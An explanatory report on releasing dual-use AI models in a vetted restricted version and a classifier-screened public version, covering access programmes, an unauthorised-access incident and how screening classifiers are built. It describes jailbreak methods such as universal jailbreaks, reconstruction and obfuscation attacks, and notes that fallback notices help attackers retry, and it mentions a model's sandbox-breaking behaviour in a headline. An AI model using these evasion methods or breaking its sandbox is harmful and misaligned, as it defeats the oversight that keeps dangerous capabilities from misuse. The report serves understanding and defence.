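# Releasing a dual-use AI model in two versions: restricted access, public classifiers, and whether both must hold

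## Why one model is released in two versions

Since 2026, AI developers have released some of their most capable models in two versions. One version has fewer safeguards and is available only to users the developer has vetted. The other is open to everyone, but separate AI systems screen requests and keep the model from answering on certain subjects, mainly cybersecurity and biology. In the leading example, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations and Claude Fable 5 for the general public on 9 June 2026. OpenAI similarly offers a security model only to approved customers of its Daybreak programme.

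Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model released under two names. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the difference between them is "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow." The public version therefore still has the abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to offer the public, and someone may find a way around the safeguards that block them.

### Dual use

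A tool or piece of knowledge is dual-use when it serves harmful ends as readily as beneficial ones. The clearest example is software security. Programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in the code that let an outsider do something the programmer never intended, such as read another person's files. A security researcher who finds one reports it so that the maintainers can patch it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the vulnerability to break in. Defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing, so writing one doesn't distinguish an attacker from a defender. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a security model from November 2026, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and develop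 working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of the browser flaws.

Biology has the same problem. A vaccine maker may need to grow a pathogen in quantity before weakening or killing it. Someone who wants to spread the disease also needs to grow it, and either could ask the same question about keeping a culture alive. Anthropic's launch post for the June models gave an example closer to current research. Adeno-associated viruses can carry gene therapies into a patient's cells, and the company tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. The Mythos models outperformed AI systems built for work on proteins, despite having no explicit training for the task. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. It also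 noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is at most an early sign of that ability.

A developer tries to limit uplift, the help that a model gives a malicious user beyond what other available sources already give. The size of the uplift depends on which sources the model is compared with. Anthropic's launch post mentions internet search engines as one such source. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) instead compared the company's models with the tools that attackers had in 2023. The choice of comparison matters more each year because, as rival models improve, an answer may add little to what is available elsewhere and still add a great deal to what was available in 2023.

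### The vocabulary of a two-version release

The two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share one set of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. This report calls these shared weights the *underlying model*. It doesn't call them the "base model" because engineers usually reserve that term for a model before fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, which reports the company's safety tests, describes "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to give the model the values of an assistant. Both versions keep their refusal training, so the model can still decline a vetted user's request. For some dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic removed such safeguards to make a separate "helpful-only" variant, which is neither of the two products.

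The *restricted version* is the underlying model with some safeguards lifted, open only to vetted users. Anthropic lifts safeguards by subject. At launch, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the security organisations that received Mythos 5, and planned to give selected biologists a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. A *trusted access programme* is a developer's procedure for vetting users and lifting specific safeguards for them.

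The *public version* is the same underlying model with classifiers around it. A *classifier* is a separate, usually smaller AI system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a blocked category. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) can answer instead, as a *fallback*. This makes sense only if the weaker model cannot do the damage itself, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. As a *safety margin*, Anthropic also set the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to the company's early figures, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is an average over all users and a poor guide to how often biologists encountered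 them.

A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that makes a model do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one harmful task, while a universal one works for a whole class of them. The 2025 safeguards report describes a universal jailbreak that draws out detailed, accurate answers to most questions within a domain. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it expected an amateur weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little help.

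### Four ways to release a dual-use model

A developer with a dual-use model has roughly four options, and the Claude models supply a case of each.

A developer can withhold the model. Outsiders then cannot misuse it unless they steal the weights, but they also get no benefit from it. Anthropic in effect did this for six weeks in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Employees began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal safety review that was the company's first of that kind, and Anthropic announced access for outside partners on 7 April.

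That announcement is the standard case of a release to vetted users alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains the decision largely by the model's skill at security work. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing and under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of rules on dangerous capabilities, had not required this. The restriction also excluded people who wanted the model for ordinary programming and research assistance, where it was far ahead of earlier Claude models.

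A developer can also release a model to everyone with classifiers in place and exempt a few users from them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures. Classifiers checked requests and answers in real time and blocked material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some customers with a legitimate need could use a model without these blocks after Anthropic reviewed their organisation's standing, compliance with its policies and information security. Few people had reason to ask for an exemption because the classifiers covered only a narrow range of questions.

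The June 2026 release combined the restricted route with the public one because the new classifiers had to cover much more than before. Anthropic was no longer certain that a narrow block on weapons questions was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model and designed the cybersecurity classifiers to cover offensive work in general. Blocks this broad also affect security defenders and vaccine researchers. The broader the blocks, the more legitimate professionals they shut out, and the stronger the case for a second version that those professionals can use.

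Anthropic also had a commercial reason. It wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards." The June system card puts Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview, its spring predecessor, on cybersecurity tests. Nine weeks after judging such skills too dangerous for general release, Anthropic released a model with those skills to the public because it now considered its safeguards robust enough.

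Unlike Mythos 5 and Fable 5, OpenAI's two models differ in ability as well as in what they refuse. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, with further training for security work. OpenAI reported that Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even on those that Astra attempted without refusing. Approved customers therefore get a more capable model for security work and fewer refusals. Someone who broke through Astra's safeguards would not get quite the same ability.

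### Where the idea came from

In 2022, the researcher Toby Shevlane called the general approach "structured access". Developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up control of them, so Shevlane proposed that developers keep the weights and let people use the model through an interface, where the developer can control who uses it and for what. Both versions of a two-version release depend on the developer keeping the weights, because neither vetting nor a classifier restrains someone who has a copy.

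*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) observed that attackers could defeat refusal training by posing as legitimate users, and it described two remedies. Developers could detect every request for a dual-use capability and pass it to classifiers that try to tell honest from malicious intent. Or they could require users to prove their identity, for instance as certified security experts, before unlocking the capability. The paper called such authorisation schemes "currently hypothetical". The 2026 releases use a form of both remedies.

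Two papers worked out the details in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described an access review in which a developer decides which uses qualify, checks the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, and then keeps checking that the person's queries match the stated purpose. Evžen Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* came closer to the later products. Wybitul traced the dilemma to safety systems lacking reliable information about who is making a request and why. Wybitul proposed refusing grey-zone requests by default and allowing them, category by category, for users who pass a check. If a user asked about a virus's surface proteins, the system would look for a biosafety certificate and ask for one if there was none.

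On this account, the scheme would also hinder decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, because an attacker "would need legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting." This works only if the system recognises the category of a request, since a question that is disguised well enough won't trigger the credential check.

Proponents of differential access, an idea from the same year, started from the needs of cyber defenders. They argued that developers had been asking how a capability might do harm, but not which defenders could safely use it. They also argued that attackers would eventually get similar tools by stealing them, using freely available models or building their own, so denying the tools to everyone would leave defenders behind. They proposed a scale that runs from actively promoting low-risk capabilities, through managed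 access, to "deny by default", under which only a few selected defenders receive the most dangerous ones. Mythos Preview fits the strict end of that scale quite well, but Fable 5 fits the scale less neatly because it is open to everyone and blocks particular subjects.

### Releases from May 2025 to November 2026

- May 2025: Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 behind classifiers under its ASL-3 measures, with exemptions for some vetted users.
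- 7 April 2026: Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners only. It later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to the product page Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together.
- June 2026: Anthropic suspended both models when the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak. They were back by 1 July, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported.
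- 1 September 2026: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair again describes as two configurations of one model.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic divided its trusted access programme for security teams into three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) extends the programme to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so vetted users can now have safeguards reduced on models that have no separately named restricted version.
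- 5 November 2026: OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Selected Daybreak customers received it first.
- 9 November 2026: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair as of mid-November 2026. The pair keeps the June design of one underlying model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a cybersecurity or life sciences programme. The safety margin has shrunk. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic reported about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. When the classifiers don't intervene, the two versions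 perform almost identically. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

### One barrier or two

A developer that vets some users and screens the rest has two controls, but they act as two layers of protection only if an attacker must defeat both to reach the dangerous capability. Then, if one failed, the other would still block the attacker. But each control may instead guard a separate route to the same underlying model, in which case defeating either one is enough. Someone with a universal jailbreak can use the public version without ever applying for vetting, while someone with a stolen or fraudulently obtained account can use the restricted version, where the developer has already lifted the relevant classifiers.

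Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report listed universal jailbreaks, abuse of exemptions and theft of the weights as different ways for an attacker to succeed. It treated publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat and rated abuse of exemptions as unlikely. At the time, exemptions were a minor addition to the public release. The restricted version has since become a separate product that security teams and life scientists can apply to use. Vetting and classifiers may back each other up, or each may guard a separate route to the same capability. If the routes are separate, strict vetting cannot make up for a weak classifier.

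## The restricted version: who is admitted and how control of access can fail

In the restricted version, the developer turns off at least some of the classifiers that cover the customer's field. The developer then relies on choosing customers carefully, monitoring their use of the model and keeping everyone else out of their accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes to do this, and both have changed the rules since their programmes began.

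### Project Glasswing and its successor

Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with a short list of mostly very large organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and around 40 more organisations received access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* rounds the April intake to about 50, so the expansion in June brought the total to roughly 200. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic argued that defenders had little time, because it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

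The US government has been involved in admissions since at least the June launch, when Anthropic worked with it to deploy Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. After the suspension that month, Anthropic restored access to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was also open only to US organisations in September.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the programme had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models but no access to Mythos, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Glasswing members moved to the highest of three new tiers and did not need fresh approval for the models they already used. By then, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners found between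 April and July. The count is based on survey data from only some of the partners, with 33 reports in all according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), and Anthropic believes the true number is higher.

### How a security team gets in

Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must first verify their identity. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the programme's help page as of early December, individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and business registration number, and an account owner or administrator must submit the application. Every applicant must describe their security work and how they will use Claude. Other requirements depend on the tier.

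| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
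| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None set |

Red Team Access covers penetration testing, in which testers look for weak points in a system by breaking into it with the owner's permission. Applicants must show that they do this work. An established testing firm needs only one outside credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. A company with its own red team (staff who play the part of an attacker) must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic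 prefers evidence that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what Red Team Access does not let it do. Anthropic and the US government review each application together. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, since Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most operators.

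Anthropic also looks at how well applicants protect their own accounts. Defense Access requires them to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the codes software uses to connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant authentication and ban static or long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks on staff, devices the organisation controls and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic's software can enforce some of these requirements, for instance by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's rules. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that they are in place.

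The help page gives these limits for each organisation but no total for the programme, so it is hard to estimate how many people now have access at each tier.

### What approval changes, and what stays in force

Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench gives some idea of how much each tier unlocks. The benchmark has ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation, and Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results. Without programme access, the safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 trials, and the model succeeded in the other four. Under Red Team Access, they never intervened, and the model completed 34 trials, or 68%. ETV Bharat reports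 a 67.6% success rate with no safeguards, the setting that represents Specialized Access.

Judging by this test, a Red Team customer gets the model's full attacking skill, and the classifiers offer no protection if Anthropic has admitted the wrong firm. But ten challenges is a small sample, and they seem not to have involved the actions that Anthropic still blocks in real time at this tier, such as deploying ransomware.

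Some prohibitions apply to everyone in the programme. They cover mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last prohibition mostly catches careless users, because competent criminals won't state their intent.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, so that it can look for misuse. The programme also requires, by default, that people can review whatever the automated checks flag. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A refused applicant can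 reapply after seven days, and one who sought a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one can use the lower tier in the meantime.

### Exemptions go by subject

Approval covers only the subject it was granted for. The June 2026 launch set this pattern by exempting cyber partners only from the cyber safeguards. AI News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust based AI access* reported that selected biologists were due to be exempted only from the biology and chemistry safeguards.

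The current programmes follow the same principle. The Cyber Verification Program has ranks, but only within its own subject, and the usual blocks on research biology apply even to an organisation with Specialized Access. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a Mythos model with safeguards that Anthropic designed for research and development in their field, and all other safeguards stay in place. Separating access by subject makes sense because a certificate in penetration testing is not evidence that someone should handle questions about biological viruses. It also limits the damage from any one stolen account.

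The life sciences programme has grown more slowly than the cyber one. In August, Anthropic reported in *Expanding support for scientists* that it had enrolled the programme's first participants in partnership with the US government. Other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models. By mid-November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Its product page does not state how many have been admitted.

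OpenAI also runs separate access programmes for biology. *Trusted access for biology research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers select institutions that have service agreements with it and examines their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Neither set of conditions includes approval for cybersecurity work.

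### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI introduced two tiers of its Daybreak programme in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gave approved users a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level safeguards that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gave approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained further for security work.

OpenAI needed a separately tuned model because Sol's training made it refuse most advanced work even without the screening. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test with requests for exploit chains, ways around authentication and similar tasks. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its screening on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

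These rates measure willingness, and the tuned model's advantage in skill was less consistent. It beat Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits but scored below Sol in an open-ended search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed the lower score to the tuned model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

Judging by the August results, an impostor in Daybreak Blue would still have met the model's trained refusals on nearly every advanced request, while an impostor in Daybreak Red would have met almost none. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 seems to have worked differently, since changing the classifier settings was enough for it to complete most of its test. The two companies used different tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

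OpenAI has since moved the boundary between the tiers. By the end of November, Daybreak Red customers could use general models such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals, as well as a tuned model. Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but kept the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval in addition to Red approval.

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, while Red is open only to businesses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A purchase or contract does not guarantee admission. After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and the reduced refusals are off by default. Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not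 pass their access on to customers. OpenAI makes an exception for some large partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as firms that may build the models into products and client work. Neither OpenAI's help page nor Anthropic's gives the number of members.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026

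The best-documented failure of a restricted release began on the day of the release. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live.

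Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning computer systems that an outside supplier runs. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that supplier.

The group apparently had help from someone with legitimate access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about how the company had set up earlier models to guess where to find this one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's finding that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when the story appeared. The members reportedly said they acted out of curiosity.

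Regular use went on for two weeks before the story broke. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the April press coverage establishes whether the company's own monitoring had noticed, whether anyone else found the same way in, or what the investigation concluded. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get in, China already had. Lindner was guessing from how easy the access looked and offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

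Lindner also argued, more convincingly, that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to the model, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic had vetted organisations, but the people who use the model include their staff and sometimes their contractors' staff. The current rules partly address this. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must submit its own application, and at the two higher tiers an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application.

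The incident is also relevant to credential sharing, although the reports do not establish that the contractor handed over a password. When several people use one person's access, the developer's records show a single approved user. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), which proposes adapting banks' identity checks to biosecurity, argues more generally that developers cannot use monitoring to trace misuse to anyone unless they have verified who their users are.

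Access control can also fail when a third party hosts the model, because the developer's controls may not extend to the supplier's systems. The Next Web attributed the April failure to that gap. The Cyber Verification Program has a milder form of the problem with Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude. Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention.

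### Four ways to lose control of access

A check that prevents one kind of access failure may do nothing about another, so it helps to keep four cases apart.

The developer may admit the wrong person. Identity documents and outside credentials make this less likely, and the tiers limit the damage. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves little time to examine applicants closely, but the safeguards at that tier still interrupted 46 of the 50 attack trials. At the Red Team tier the safeguards interrupted none, so protection depends entirely on the evidence that Anthropic demands from applicants. That evidence mainly shows that a firm does security work. It is weaker proof of good intentions, since a skilled criminal may hold the same certificates as a skilled defender.

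Even when every identity check works as intended, a properly admitted user can still misuse the model. For example, a penetration tester might use it against a company that never agreed to a test. The request may look exactly like the tester's normal work, and the model cannot verify whether a contract exists. Only monitoring has much chance of catching this. As *Know Your Scientist* argues, identity verification alone will miss a user who drifts into misuse gradually.

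One weakness in Anthropic's arrangements is that organisations with a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention. Anthropic plans to replace these exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer would carry out any human review. This is reasonable if the suspect is a rogue employee, but much less reassuring if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the reviewers would answer to the organisation under suspicion.

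Credentials can also leak from an honest user to a dishonest one. Both developers have concentrated on this risk, probably because it has well-tested technical remedies. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login, for all individual Daybreak accounts. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* explains that nobody can phish or copy such a credential. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that requests through its programming interface come from network addresses on an approved list. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys, a thief can use a stolen key only until it expires. None of these measures stops approved users from deliberately letting someone else use an open session.

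Finally, an outsider may break into a partner's systems. An intruder who controls an approved machine on an approved network can pass many of the checks that would stop someone with only a stolen password. The April incident is closest to this case, though the contractor's reported role also makes it partly a misuse of legitimate access.

One remedy is to give partners less access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a specific output such as a patch. Since August, its code-scanning tool, Claude Security, has run Mythos in the background and shown customers the findings without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic has since begun to accept applications for other firms' defensive products that work the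 same way, but it does not yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model. This approach reduces the number of places where an intruder could reach Mythos, but not to zero, because a firm that runs such a product still needs its own connection to the model.

In all four cases the developer can cut off access once it knows what has happened, which it could not do if the weights were stolen. Fast detection therefore matters as much as strict admission, and the April group had access for at least two weeks.

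### Who gets left out

The programmes' terms give grounds for the complaint that vetting favours large and American organisations. Glasswing's launch partners were among the most prominent organisations in technology and finance. For a time only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and the US government still takes part in every review for Specialized Access. A company with its own red team can use an annual report or a security audit to help it qualify for Red Team Access, and a large company is likely to have these already. Independent researchers cannot apply for the highest tiers at either developer. Lindner feared that small companies would find it hardest to keep up with AI-driven attacks, and under these terms they may also wait longest for the best defensive tools.

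Anthropic gives its reasons in an October edition of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", but it must be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does. It also considers the legal environment, including the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It does not list size or nationality among its reasons, although the legal test will be harder for applicants from some countries to meet. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

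The reply is fairly convincing for the lowest tier. Individuals, open-source maintainers and small firms can all apply for Defense Access, and nobody needs approval to have Claude review code or patch known flaws. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI also takes individual applications for Daybreak Blue and describes the programme as a way to democratise access for defenders. The reply is weaker for the highest tier, because a foreign operator with a genuine need must wait for a decision that involves another country's government and has no target date.

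Admitting more organisations would ease the complaint but make leaks more likely. Lindner argued that each organisation added to the April partners increased the chance that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

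## The public version: how requests are screened and rerouted

Anyone can use the public version, so the developer usually knows little about who sent a request and has to judge the request itself. Anthropic runs two automated checks on conversations with Fable 5. A request that fails them goes to a weaker model or gets no answer.

### One request through Fable 5

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit. As the model processes the request, it computes activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next. A probe, a very small classifier, uses these numbers to score how suspicious the exchange looks. The probe screens all traffic, and an exchange it doesn't flag gets a normal answer.

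A flagged exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise offensive cyber work. According to the June system card, Anthropic combines this classifier's result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. If the combined result clears the exchange, Fable 5 answers as usual. The card describes these two stages for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the biology classifiers similar but does not describe their stages.

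Screening continues while the model works. This matters most in agentic tasks, where the model takes many steps by itself, such as running a program and reading the result. In ExploitBench, one such test, a model builds exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable 5, but only after an average of 27 turns out of a budget of 300. The stronger model did the work in those early turns, though it may have been harmless preparation, such as reading code.

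What happens to a flagged request depends on the product, according to the card's opening chapter (Anthropic, 2026). In the web, desktop and mobile apps, an Opus model automatically answers as a fallback, and the user sees a notice naming the model. In the Messages API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Developers can write their own fallback or opt in to one on Anthropic's servers, which records the switch in the response. A few other Claude interfaces always fall back, and customers can't turn this off.

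Honest users can see from the notice and the category why an answer is worse than usual or missing, but attackers can also see that an attempt has failed, which makes it easier to adjust the wording and try again. Anthropic could hide the switch, but then a biologist might rely on an answer from Opus, thinking it came from Fable.

At launch, Opus 4.8 was the fallback model for every flagged subject, including attempts at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). By August, biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 instead. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still uses Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, although Anthropic has since released stronger Opus models.

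### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic trains these classifiers with a method that Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with a "constitution", a written set of rules that defines which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Language models use these rules to generate many artificial conversations, some harmful and some acceptable. The developers vary these conversations to cover more forms of attack, and add a large amount of ordinary, harmless text so that the classifier also learns what not to flag. They then train the classifier on all of this data.

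This approach lets a developer change what the classifier flags by rewriting the rules and generating new data, without collecting thousands of real examples of misuse. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution with more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then confirmed that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing.

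The cyber classifiers relied less on rules alone. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its policy and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added attacks that its automated red-teamers had generated. It also gave more weight to long agentic tasks, because it thinks these make widespread abuse possible.

### From the 2025 design to the 2026 design

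The 2025 system had two classifiers. One examined the user's prompt, and the other examined the model's answer as it appeared, without seeing the prompt. The output classifier was meant to stop common universal jailbreaks, such as filling a prompt with dozens of examples in which an assistant complies. The input classifier was partly meant to catch attempts to evade the output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

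Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also found two kinds of attack that got through. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful question through something innocent, such as a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier that checks the answer without the prompt may then fail to flag it.

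Both tricks make the model less capable, but by different amounts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker might therefore find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it cost 50% more to run than the two older classifiers because a larger model had to check every piece of output. Anthropic reduced the cost by running a cheaper classifier first.

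When the first stage flags a harmless exchange, the second stage normally clears it, and the user notices nothing. Anthropic can therefore use a weak model for the first stage and set it to flag very readily. Only the second stage has to be precise. It takes more compute, but it only examines the traffic that the first stage sends on. In the final version, the first stage sent on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 50 in every 100,000 requests.

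The first stage in the final version is a linear probe. For each token (a word or part of a word), it multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a raw score, *z*. A standard function then turns the score into a probability of harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

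Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe must score every token. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns to weapons, and simple training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening. The researchers instead weighted each position *t* in proportion to exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*), where *z̄ₜ* is the average score over the last 16 tokens and *τ* controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Positions with high average scores count heavily and those with low ones count little, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without being penalised for how the conversation ends. A confident false alarm still carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

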